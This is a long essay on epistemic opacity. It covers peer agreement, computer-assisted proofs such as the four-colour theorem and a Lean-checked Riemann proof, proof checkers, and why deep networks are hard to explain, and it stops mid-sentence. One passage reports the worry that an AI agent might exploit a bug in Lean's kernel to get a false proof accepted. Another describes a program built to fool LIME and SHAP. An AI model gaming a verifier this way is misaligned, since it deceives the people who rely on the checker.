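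Agreement at this level is still useful to a patient. If one radiologist misses a tumour that another would have caught, their errors are at least partly independent, so by Goldman's formula a second reading adds information. Ten radiologists who agreed on everything might all have learned the same mistake from the same teacher. When two readers disagree, the patient also learns that the film is hard to read, which they would not have learned from a single confident verdict.

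The study measured only one of the three things that peers do. The radiologists read the films separately and did not examine each other's reasons. If they had discussed the films, they might have settled some disagreements by pointing, as Carlson did, to the part of the image that mattered. Other disagreements would probably have remained, with one radiologist seeing a suspicious shadow and another seeing ordinary tissue. For those films, the radiologists would learn more from a follow-up, such as a biopsy, than from further argument. Chick sexers had a quicker and cruder check, which was to cut open any bird they could not agree about.

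## Can a group survey what no single person can?

A second radiologist can reread a whole mammogram, but no one person can recheck a whole drug simulation built by forty people, each of whom relies on colleagues for most of it. Humphreys compared simulations with large teams in 2009. He noted that science had already moved from single researchers who could verify an entire procedure to groups in which no one person understands all of it. He still thought that the opacity of simulations had a very different source. Some colleague understands whatever one team member does not, but nobody on the team can keep up with a simulation while it runs.

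If Humphreys is right, a group can survey more than any one person can and still survey less than a computer. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a reader can check whether each line of a proof follows from the lines before it.

### A proof by about a hundred people

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into finite simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes, and a theorem classifies all the finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that nobody had ever read all of it.

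Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but the proof had a gap that mathematicians needed another 1,221 pages to fill in 2004. In October 2026 Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, finished translating the proof into a form that a computer can check, and found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A 1986 argument for the theorem relied on a claim that fails for one group, PSL₂(49), and nobody noticed for almost 40 years. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is still true, and Axiom's team repaired the proof with the help of two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon.

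Axiom also found many smaller errors, including dropped hypotheses. For example, one author proves a lemma only for odd numbers, and another later uses it for all numbers. A collective survey is especially prone to this mistake because both authors may have worked carefully on their own parts.

Specialists could have understood every page of the 1986 argument, so its opacity to everyone else was individual. But they missed the error, so we can't assume that a group has surveyed a proof just because it could.

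### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border never match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They imagined the smallest map that needs five colours and showed that it would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of countries. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it needs only four colours if every smaller map does. The smallest five-colour map therefore could not contain any of the arrangements, so no such map exists.

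Duede and Davey (2024) report in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the computer Appel and Haken used to prove the four color theorem ran for more than a month, and that nobody has yet found a proof that a person can check without a computer. Appel and Haken recalled that mathematicians who had not followed the work were "rather dismayed".

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that knowledge of the four-colour theorem is empirical, like knowledge in physics. Mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that one of them can go over it and verify each step. No mathematician had done that for this proof, yet mathematicians accepted the theorem. Tymoczko concluded that they were relying on an extra premise, that carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims. He considered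 this premise empirical because people support it by testing equipment.

Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. Simon publishes ordinary proofs for years, then starts to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it. The Martians have always found him right, so they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same logical form, although there is better evidence that computers are reliable.

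Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that this was nothing new, because anyone who does a long sum by hand also relies on being a dependable calculator. Paul Teller argued the same year that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof. He held that an argument too long to survey may still be a proof, and that computers have only added ways to check proofs.

In his 1998 reply, Tyler Burge compares relying on a computer to relying on memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof remembers proving a lemma that morning and uses it. She doesn't test her memory first, and her paper will include no premise about its reliability. Burge holds that she is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has some reason to doubt it. He extends this to Appel and Haken's program, which did what they would have done themselves, only faster and without tiring. On his view, their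 grounds for the theorem are the mathematical reasoning that the machine carried out for them. Evidence of a malfunction would undermine those grounds, but they could have those grounds without evidence that the machine was working.

Duede and Davey side with Burge. They grant that engineers must test a computer before anyone can treat it this way, but think the tests establish only that it is carrying out the mathematicians' reasoning. A follower of Tymoczko could fairly answer that this is Tymoczko's premise in different words.

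Both sides of that dispute take for granted that people understood the program, and this matters more to the question of opacity than the dispute itself. At any moment Appel and Haken could have said, at least in principle, which arrangement the machine had reached and what it was testing. Duede and Davey call such a program "mathematically transparent". Burge contrasts this kind of program with a genius rather like Simon, whose reasoning nobody else can follow. If the genius has been right often enough, others have inductive grounds to believe the next result, but Duede and Davey deny that such grounds amount to mathematical knowledge.

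So Humphreys was right that no group could follow the running of the program, but this opacity mattered less than one might expect because people could inspect the method. The theorem itself remained puzzling even after Robin Thomas and three colleagues found a proof with only 633 arrangements. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas still called the result "not yet fully understood". Beisbart's super-scientist Susan was in a similar position, having checked every step without seeing why the result came out as it did.

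### What a proof checker does

A trained network is more like the genius than like Appel and Haken's program. Duede and Davey simplify the program's task to deciding whether each of 1,834 graphs can be coloured with four colours, and imagine a network that learned to do this from examples and has never made a mistake. If it classifies all 1,834 as four-colourable, mathematicians have only strong inductive evidence for the theorem, because nobody can say how the network assessed any of the graphs. If it classifies one as not four-colourable, and mathematicians confirm by hand that the graph needs five colours, they know that the theorem is false.

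Their remedy for long proofs is to make the network write its proof in a strict formal language and pass it to a separate program that people do understand. Lean is a programming language made for this. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's users accept a proof only once the kernel, a small program at Lean's centre, has checked it.

The kernel does the tedious work of checking each step of a proof. Given a proof that the square of every even number is even, and a proof that 6 is even, it accepts that the square of 6 is even, because the general statement applies to any even number. If the second proof had established only that 6 is positive, the kernel would reject the step. The check does not depend on how anyone came up with the proof. Specialists can read the kernel itself, and a reader who trusts it does not need to read the proof.

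But the kernel can have bugs, and a bad enough bug would make it accept a false proof. Breitner reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried that an AI agent told to prove a hard theorem might exploit a bug instead. He had not seen an agent do so without being asked. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several checkers written by different programmers. Breitner wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

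### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from one well-understood series. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude, the company's language model. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), versions in ordinary mathematical prose had run to more than 250,000 pages.

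A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. One of them, nanoda, checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

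These confirmations carry different weight under Goldman's formula for agreeing experts. The dozens of people who compiled the code ran the same software on the same files, so a bug in Lean's kernel would have fooled them all. Their agreement mainly rules out damaged files and faulty machines. Checkers written by different people in different programming languages are much less likely to share a mistake.

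No checker can verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But in Lean 0 is a natural number, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

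That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A formal statement that is easier to prove than the real one is more dangerous, because a machine may prove it. Sometimes the code never states the paper's main theorem at all. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026.

Definitions need the same scrutiny. Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to 43.1 million lines, but the definitions needed to state the theorem take up only about 5,600, according to the Xena post. At ten seconds a line, a person could read those definitions in two working days, while the proof would take 60 years. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof went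 through, presumably because a mistake in one of them would probably have made the theorem false. By contrast, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people wrote that statement.

The Riemann proof itself is short enough for a group to read. At ten seconds a line, its 17 million lines would take about 47,000 hours, or 24 years at 2,000 working hours a year. One person could just about do that in a career, and a team of 24 could do it in a year. Ten seconds is far too short for a difficult step, so the real figures would be much higher, but still far below those for a simulation with billions of steps a second.

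On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a shorter proof of the same theorems, in about 76,000 lines. At the same pace, reading it would take 211 hours, or a little over five weeks. Rubinstein tested it with six checkers the next day, and all six accepted it (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Sernau's group also posted a "readable edition" of 300,000 lines, which would take about 21 weeks to read. A shorter proof is evidently not always easier to follow, probably because the compact version leaves more for the reader to work out.

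Within a day or two of the proof's release, people had begun to divide up the work of understanding it. Rubinstein, with the help of several AI models, wrote a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which the guide proves outright. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in 14 components and traces the difficulty to a single estimate about prime numbers. Readers who assume the estimate can study how the rest follows and leave the estimate to others. This could be the start of a collective survey, but the work was far from finished. According to Torres's summary of his reaction, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years. In the meantime, mathematicians had excellent grounds for believing the hypothesis, but nobody could explain from start to finish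 why it is true.

### An opaque process with a surveyable product

Nobody can trace how Claude's weights led to its part of the Riemann proof, but readers can check the proof line by line, however long that takes. If the same model had written a valid proof of only five pages, a specialist might check it in an afternoon, but the model would be just as opaque.

The opacity of a process is a poor guide to the opacity of its product, and readers of a proof need only the product. Mathematicians have long judged one another's work without needing to know how it was produced. Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess gave him his formulas, and other mathematicians set about proving them.

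People may still need a machine to check products that they could check unaided in principle. Duede and Davey discuss a 2023 project in which a language model wrote short programs, a scoring program kept the best ones, and the model built on those. The project aimed to find a large *cap set*, which here is a set of points, each with eight coordinates that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. It found one with 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Duede and Davey write that a human mathematician can easily check it. But 512 points make 130,816 pairs, and each pair rules out exactly one other point. Without a computer or some clever use of symmetry, checking them at ten seconds a pair would take about nine weeks of full-time work. A few lines of ordinary code, which anyone who can program can read, can do it almost instantly.

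### Discovery and justification

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, makes a similar argument for science in general. Philosophers have long distinguished how a scientist finds an idea from what justifies accepting it. Duede argues that a network's opacity does no harm as long as scientists use the network only to find ideas and then justify them by other means.

One of his examples comes from the study of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was connected with a number called its signature, which they calculate in a different way, but they did not know how. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. Its predictions were correct about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and depended mostly on three of the measurements. The mathematicians used those three to formulate a conjecture, found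 counterexamples, corrected it, and proved the corrected version without referring to the network.

Duede's other example is less clear-cut. Geophysicists trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. The usual measure of such predictions is the chance that a place that had an aftershock gets a higher score than a place that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85. The researchers then found three physical quantities, absent from the earlier theory, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a formula that had only two adjustable numbers. Duede's argument still holds, since a theory that the network suggested can be tested without the network. But geophysicists can't prove a theory of earthquakes, so they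 have to keep testing it against new earthquakes.

Duede agrees that a network's opacity gets in the way of justifying its output when that output is itself the claim people want to rely on. He gives the example of protein folding, where researchers want to use the protein shape that a network predicts. Medical and legal decisions are often like this. If a network gives a mammogram a score of 0.83 for cancer, the radiologist may look again, notice a shadow she had missed, and order a biopsy. In that case the network only directed her attention, and the biopsy justifies the diagnosis. But if she looks again and sees nothing, she has only the score, with no steps she can check.

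A biopsy can check a diagnosis, but no similar test can check a score that puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 60 per cent. If the judge releases him and he commits no crime, that doesn't make the score wrong, because it gave him a 40 per cent chance of not reoffending.

A language model can give a page of reasons for its diagnosis, and a doctor who can fully justify the diagnosis from those reasons no longer depends on the model. But medical reasons seldom form a proof. One of them may be that a shadow looks malignant, which a proof-checking kernel cannot verify.

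Duede and Davey leave open how far transparent checkers could work outside mathematics. In drug dosing, they seem to work only for some recommendations. If an opaque network recommends 300 milligrams for a child of 20 kilograms, a pharmacist can multiply the child's weight by the recommended rate of 15 milligrams per kilogram and get the same answer, so it hardly matters how the network reached it. If the network recommends 240 milligrams, she learns from the same multiplication only that it has departed from the usual rate. The network may have detected poor kidney function in the child's blood values, or it may have made a mistake.

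## What would make a deep network opaque to every human?

The pharmacist cannot tell why the network recommended 240 milligrams instead of 300, but its engineers might be able to. The network is essentially opaque only if no human could find out why.

Writers have argued that deep networks are opaque to every human, citing the large number of calculations, what the numbers inside a network represent, how training produces them, and the difficulty of searching a network for an explanation. These arguments don't all support the same conclusion.

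### Fourteen billion steps

A language model with 7 billion weights is small by current standards. To produce one token, it multiplies nearly every weight by a number and adds the product to a running total, which takes about 14 billion arithmetic steps. A person doing one step a second without stopping would need some 440 years. An answer of 400 tokens, roughly a page, would take about 177,000 years. Even a thousand people sharing the work, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need almost two years for each token and nearly eight centuries for the page.

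Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a large enough program is opaque to every human because the record of its run would take more than a lifetime to read. Humphreys attributed this kind of opacity to speed, but Creel argues that speed makes little difference. Even a simple sum on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, yet a programmer can read the record of it afterwards.

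Creel also doubts that reading one record would be enough. Tracing one input to its output shows a person only one path through the program, which might be unusually easy, such as one that leads straight to an error message. To judge the whole program, a person needs to know how its parts work together, and 440 years of checking multiplications might not reveal that.

But if checking every multiplication wouldn't explain the output, perhaps single multiplications are not the elements that matter. Beisbart raised the same doubt about simulations. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist who also writes on philosophy, has an example that shows how a shorter description can replace the steps. A number x passes through two units in turn. The first changes x to 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and otherwise leaves it alone. The second multiplies what it receives by 4 and adds 3 if that number is above 15,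 and otherwise leaves it alone. One rule with three cases does the same work:

- if x is 15 or less, the output is x
- if x is above 15 but no more than 30, the output is 4x + 3
- if x is above 30, the output is 12x + 19

Someone who knows this rule can predict every output and forget about the units.

The argument from size also needs the premise that no description short enough for a person to grasp would be accurate enough. Søgaard notes that engineers can delete 19 of every 20 weights in some networks with only a small loss of performance. A 7-billion-weight model cut down that far would still have 350 million weights, and a person would need 22 years to compute one token. Shorter descriptions are possible, but they tend to match the network less well. Søgaard compares them to summaries of *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary leaves out even more than a one-page summary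 does.

How much a summary can leave out depends on what people want to know. The pharmacist may need to know only whether the child's kidney values lowered the dose. That answer could be short and accurate even if a full description of the network would be extremely long.

### Søgaard's five properties

Søgaard also asked which properties make deep networks opaque, and separated two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. A doctor can explain a cancer diagnosis in the same two ways, by pointing to a patch on the scan or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms turned out to have cancer.

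Søgaard tests a property by adding it to a model that people find easy to follow, such as a decision tree (a short series of nested if-then questions). If the model becomes opaque, the property is enough to cause opacity.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Its values vary smoothly instead of being yes or no | No | No |
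| Nonlinearity | Its output need not change in proportion to its input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its weights have no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training adjusts it after each small batch of examples, in some order | No | Yes, unless every order gives the same result |

Søgaard uses familiar cases in many of his arguments for the "no" entries. Income tax is nonlinear because the rate changes above a threshold, yet people understand it. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density, so a quantity made from other quantities can still be understandable. Søgaard found no small model that was inference-opaque, whatever its other properties. He answers the objection that the combination of properties matters by arguing that some methods people usually regard as transparent are also large, instrumental and incremental. He admits that he has not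 proved that size is the only source of opacity.

The single-weight dosing network shows why the order of training matters. Each training step closed 80 per cent of the gap between the current weight and the right one. Suppose the weight starts at 10 again and there are now two examples, both children of 20 kilograms. One should receive 300 milligrams and the other, who has weak kidneys, 240. If the 300 example comes first, the weight goes to 14 and then to 12.4. If the 240 example comes first, it goes to 11.6 and then to 14.32. The trained network will recommend 248 milligrams in the first case and about 286 in the second, and no one could work out the order from the finished weight alone.

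Søgaard's claim about size is less secure. A decision tree with a billion endings is inference-opaque by his definition, because nobody could take in the whole tree. But if the tree is well balanced, about 30 yes-or-no questions lead to any ending, and a patient could go through the 30 that led to hers in a few minutes. The 7-billion-weight model has no such short path, because nearly every weight contributes to every output. Size makes a particular decision hard to explain only when the decision depends on a large part of the model.

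His definition also concerns what experts can say when they inspect a network. Opacity in this sense is weaker than essential opacity, because an expert who learns nothing from inspecting the weights might still learn a lot from experiments.

### Which kind of transparency is missing?

Creel's distinction between three kinds of transparency helps to locate a deep network's opacity. Functional transparency is knowledge of a program's algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of its code, and run transparency is knowledge of a particular run. Having one doesn't guarantee having another.

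Run transparency is mostly achievable if developers publish everything about a network. A record of the run can matter even when the code is perfect. For example, cosmic rays corrupt data from balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody could discover that by reading the program.

A deep network is structurally transparent only in a limited sense. A programmer can read the code and, at least in a smaller network, trace how each unit responds to a new image. But the units are so simple and numerous that the programmer can't work out from a map of their connections how much each one contributed to the result.

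A large network lacks functional transparency. People know the algorithm they wrote to do the learning, but they cannot state the algorithm that the learning produces as a set of high-level rules. Creel describes why this worried physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, who detect 600 million particle collisions each second and keep only about 100. Some proposed letting a network choose which to keep. If nobody can state the network's rule, physicists cannot tell what kinds of collision they would never see.

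She does not think people should give up on transparency, because they can often get the part they need. Google researchers generated images that a network would label as dumbbells, and found that many of the dumbbells had arms attached. The network had probably seen few dumbbells without someone lifting them. The researchers could correct this with new photographs, although they still did not know the network's full rule. (How much researchers have since recovered from larger networks is a separate matter.)

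Still, Creel holds that nobody can eliminate all the opacity of complex computation, partly because the factors that influence a network's output differ in kind as well as number from the reasons people would offer.

### What do the numbers stand for?

A different kind of representation would be a bigger obstacle to human understanding than a long computation. Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) made representational opacity a central concept in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* argues that deep networks represent things differently from most scientific models. In most scientific models, each variable stands for one thing, such as temperature. In a deep network, many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps to represent many features. The representation is also implicit, so someone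 has to work out what it refers to, often without a known method.

Spreading information over several units of a network hides it but doesn't make it unknowable. Suppose a network that sets drug doses scores a child's weight as 3 and kidney function as 1, then stores the sum of the scores, 4, in one unit and their difference, 2, in another. Neither unit represents weight or kidney function alone, so an engineer who looked at them separately would learn little. But an engineer who knew how the scores were stored could recover both, because (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1.

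Alvarado and Humphreys also had the more radical worry that some representations may have "features that do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and they asked whether some of these are permanently unknowable. If so, there might be no concepts to translate the code into. For example, a network might lower the dose whenever 40 blood values form a pattern that no physiologist has named.

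People might still come to understand the pattern even though it has no name. Physiologists could name it, find out which patients have it, and test how it affects the drug. If the pattern depends on a few values in a simple way, they could understand it as they understand momentum. If its only accurate description ran to thousands of conditions, nobody could hold it in mind, but the obstacle would again be length. Nobody has shown that networks use features that people could not understand even from a short description.

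Greif finds a source of opacity that even a simple program would have. A computer's basic operations are like letters of the alphabet, which don't represent anything until they form words, whereas a single brush stroke in a painting can represent an object. Since the same operations can model almost anything, nobody can tell from them alone what a program is about. People can sometimes work this out by using outside knowledge to interpret the output. Greif suspects that this is hard to do with deep networks, because their designers do not build them to resemble what they model.

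Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about how a network works, or h-opacity, from opacity about what it has learned, or w-opacity. He compares a network with the equation for a mass bouncing on a spring. A physicist using the equation knows that one symbol stands for the height of the mass and another for friction. People give meanings to a network's inputs and outputs, but the weights in between need no meaning for the network to predict well. So an engineer might follow every step of a network's calculation without learning what pattern it had found in the data.

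Boge thinks this second kind of opacity is unique to deep networks. Søgaard disagrees, because other learning methods also create categories that people had no word for. If Boge is right, a network could help scientists discover something long before they could explain it.

### Does opacity prevent understanding?

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* states an assumption behind many of these worries, which is that models seem to help people understand the world only if people understand the models. Sullivan rejects this assumption in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*.

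Sullivan starts with Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Two kinds of coin lie on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. People can learn from this model without following any particular coin or knowing whether Schelling used a computer or a chessboard. But they need evidence that real families move for similar reasons, because without it the model shows only how segregation *could* arise. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

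She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is good, at least for the white skin that made up most of the training data.
- Another, called deep patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 medical problems. The link is weaker, because the network may partly track doctors' decisions to order tests.
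- The last guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it could tell which was which 91 per cent of the time. Its designers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose.

People can learn much more from the first network than from the last, so Sullivan concludes that the link, rather than opacity, limits understanding.

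The comparison shows that opacity is not the only limit, but it is harder to separate from the other limit than Sullivan suggests. What doctors know about moles supports the first network's classifications only if the network responds to the mole. Sullivan mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. She recommends maps that highlight the parts of an image that mattered most, so that engineers can reject such networks, but these maps make the network less opaque. She also grants that people who knew only a model's inputs and outputs would understand very little from it.

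Her argument concerns what people can learn about a disease or a society. A patient who asks why the network gave her own mole a high score is asking a different question, which good evidence about moles in general doesn't answer.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* also holds that opacity is a handicap only for some purposes. Biologists who want to explain how a cancer works need to know how a network's variables relate to one another. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can check the network's sorting against clinical and laboratory measurements.

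### Why learning is hard to follow

Even if people came to understand a trained network, they might not understand how it got that way. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* argues that training resembles natural systems, such as the weather, in which small differences can grow. It gives three reasons:

- *The starting weights matter.* Programs usually begin training with random weights, and engineers choose the range to draw them from. In one experiment, a network learned with one choice and failed to learn with another. In a different experiment, the choice changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points.
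- *The weights affect one another.* How much a weight changes depends on the current error, which depends on all the other weights, which are changing as well.
- *The data matter in ways people cannot see.* Researchers altered a single training image so slightly that the eye could not detect it, and the resulting network changed its verdict on 16 of 30 test images.

A formula that biologists use for animal populations illustrates this difficulty. It multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 1 minus that number, then multiplies the result by 4. Each answer becomes the starting number for the next round. After ten rounds, a start of 0.51 gives about 0.530, but a start of 0.52 gives about 0.996. Anyone with a calculator can check every round, but hardly anyone could have guessed the results.

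Training is similar, because researchers can have the complete code, data and starting weights and repeat every step, but still be unable to predict how it will go. The paper concludes that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing them would fundamentally change how networks learn. That may be true, but a process nobody can predict might still be explainable afterwards.

A person can judge a network's output without knowing the network's history. Søgaard imagines two networks with identical weights, one produced by training and the other by an extremely lucky random draw. The second has no training history, but it is exactly as easy or hard to explain as the first.

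### Searching for circuits

A *circuit* is a part of a network that does a particular job. If the pharmacist's engineers could find a small circuit that produced the 240-milligram recommendation, they might be able to explain it. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard such searches are for any computer.

One version of the task is to find, for a single input, a small set of units that still gives the same output when all the others are off. The obvious method is to try every set. But a network with only 100 units has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sets, and a computer testing a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

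Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding the smallest such circuit is NP-hard, even in a plain layered network. No method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Many versions of the task stay hard even if the engineers accept an approximate answer.

Less ambitious requests can be easy to meet. If the engineers only want a circuit with at least one unit it cannot do without, they can switch units off one at a time, leaving each one off, until the output changes. They then switch the last unit back on. For 100 units, this takes at most 100 tests. The remaining circuit produces the output and needs that last unit, though it may be far from the smallest circuit that would work.

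What does this mean for one particular trained network? NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. To prove it, researchers typically construct networks that encode difficult logic puzzles, and training may seldom or never produce anything like them. Engineers might find the circuits in a real network because they have a good rule of thumb, or because training happened to leave it tidy. If somebody proposes a circuit for one input, the engineers can check it by running the network once with the other units off. (Checking that it works for *every* input is much harder.)

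The results imply that, if P ≠ NP, no method can be guaranteed to quickly find the smallest circuit behind every decision by every network. Even if a method did find the smallest circuit, people might not understand it, because it might contain a million units.

### Four senses of "impossible"

People who call it impossible to understand a network may mean any of four things:

- *For one person now.* The pharmacist cannot explain the 240 milligrams this afternoon. If someone else could, the opacity is individual.
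- *Within a useful time.* A team could explain the recommendation, but only after the child had gone home. Schliesser leaves open whether such opacity comes from physical limits or from a judgement that finding out would cost too much. If cost is the reason, more money might remove it.
- *For human minds with tools.* No person could grasp an adequate explanation, however long they had and whatever instruments they used. This is essential opacity.
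- *In principle.* Logic or the laws of nature rule out an explanation that any mind could grasp.

Something impossible in principle is also impossible in the other three senses, but the reverse does not hold. The figure of 440 years shows that nobody can follow every step of a large network by hand in a lifetime, but it doesn't rule out understanding a shorter description. The argument from alien concepts would show essential opacity if some features had no description short enough for a person to understand, but that remains a conjecture. The work on learning mainly concerns what researchers can predict before training, and the hardness results concern what a computer can always find quickly. None of these arguments shows that a trained network is impossible to understand in principle, since it is a finite list of numbers and operations that anyone with the files can look up.

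Whether a deep network is opaque to every human depends largely on which tools people may use to understand it. If a second network generates the explanation that the first lowered the dose because of the child's kidneys, the pharmacist has only replaced one opaque process with another. But she can test the explanation by entering normal kidney values and running the first network again. If the recommended dose rises from 240 to 300 milligrams, she has learned something about why it was low without tracing the network's calculations.

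## How much of a network's reasoning have people recovered?

When the pharmacist enters normal kidney values and reruns the network, she sees how the output changes without looking inside the network. Some researchers have turned this approach into general methods for explaining any network's output. Others, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, study the weights themselves and try to work out which computations produce the output. They have explained a few very small networks almost completely, but large ones only in part.

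### Explanations from outside the network

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a network's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. Two of the best-known methods are LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Suppose the dosing network in effect multiplies a child's weight by 15 and reduces the result by a fifth if the kidneys are weak. For children much like the one who was given 240 milligrams, LIME's formula might show the dose rising by 12 milligrams per kilogram, which is true only of children with weak kidneys.

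LIME can expose a bad network. The wolf classifier that relied on snow comes from the paper that introduced LIME, and it was deliberately trained badly. Of 27 graduate students who saw some of its predictions, ten trusted it. After they also saw which parts of each picture LIME had highlighted, only three did.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It compares the child with other patients and divides the difference in the network's output among the child's features. There are usually many comparison patients, but one is enough to show the method. If that patient weighs 10 kilograms and has healthy kidneys, the network recommends 150 milligrams, which is 90 milligrams less than the child's dose.

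- If we change the weight first, the dose rises by 150, and the kidneys then lower it by 60.
- If we change the kidneys first, the dose falls by 30, and the weight then raises it by 120.

SHAP averages over the two orders. It assigns +135 milligrams to the weight and −45 to the kidneys, which add up to 90. These figures are correct, but a pharmacist could easily misread them. If this child had healthy kidneys, the dose would be 60 milligrams higher, not 45. SHAP would have assigned −60 to the kidneys if the comparison patient had also weighed 20 kilograms.

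A bigger problem is that neither method, in its general form, uses information about how the network works. As with Hoffman's formulas for clinicians' judgements, two networks that always give the same outputs will get the same explanation, even if they calculate those outputs in very different ways.

The altered inputs may also be unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a program that based its predictions about real defendants on race. When it detected an artificial record of the kind LIME and SHAP generate, it switched to an irrelevant feature. LIME then ranked that feature as the most important, and the trick often worked on SHAP too. Few developers would do this deliberately, but a network built without this intent may also behave differently on records that no real person could have.

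Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). For even moderately flexible networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing when someone uses their scores to infer how changing a feature would change the output. The pharmacist's single test with normal kidney values measures that effect directly.

So these methods can have low *faithfulness*, which is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what produced the answer. Researchers have to look at the computation to raise faithfulness.

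### A network that adds on a circle

The clearest success so far is with a network that does addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, on which 0 follows 112. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, since the ordinary sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums. They gave it no rule for addition. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

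Nanda worked out what the finished network does:

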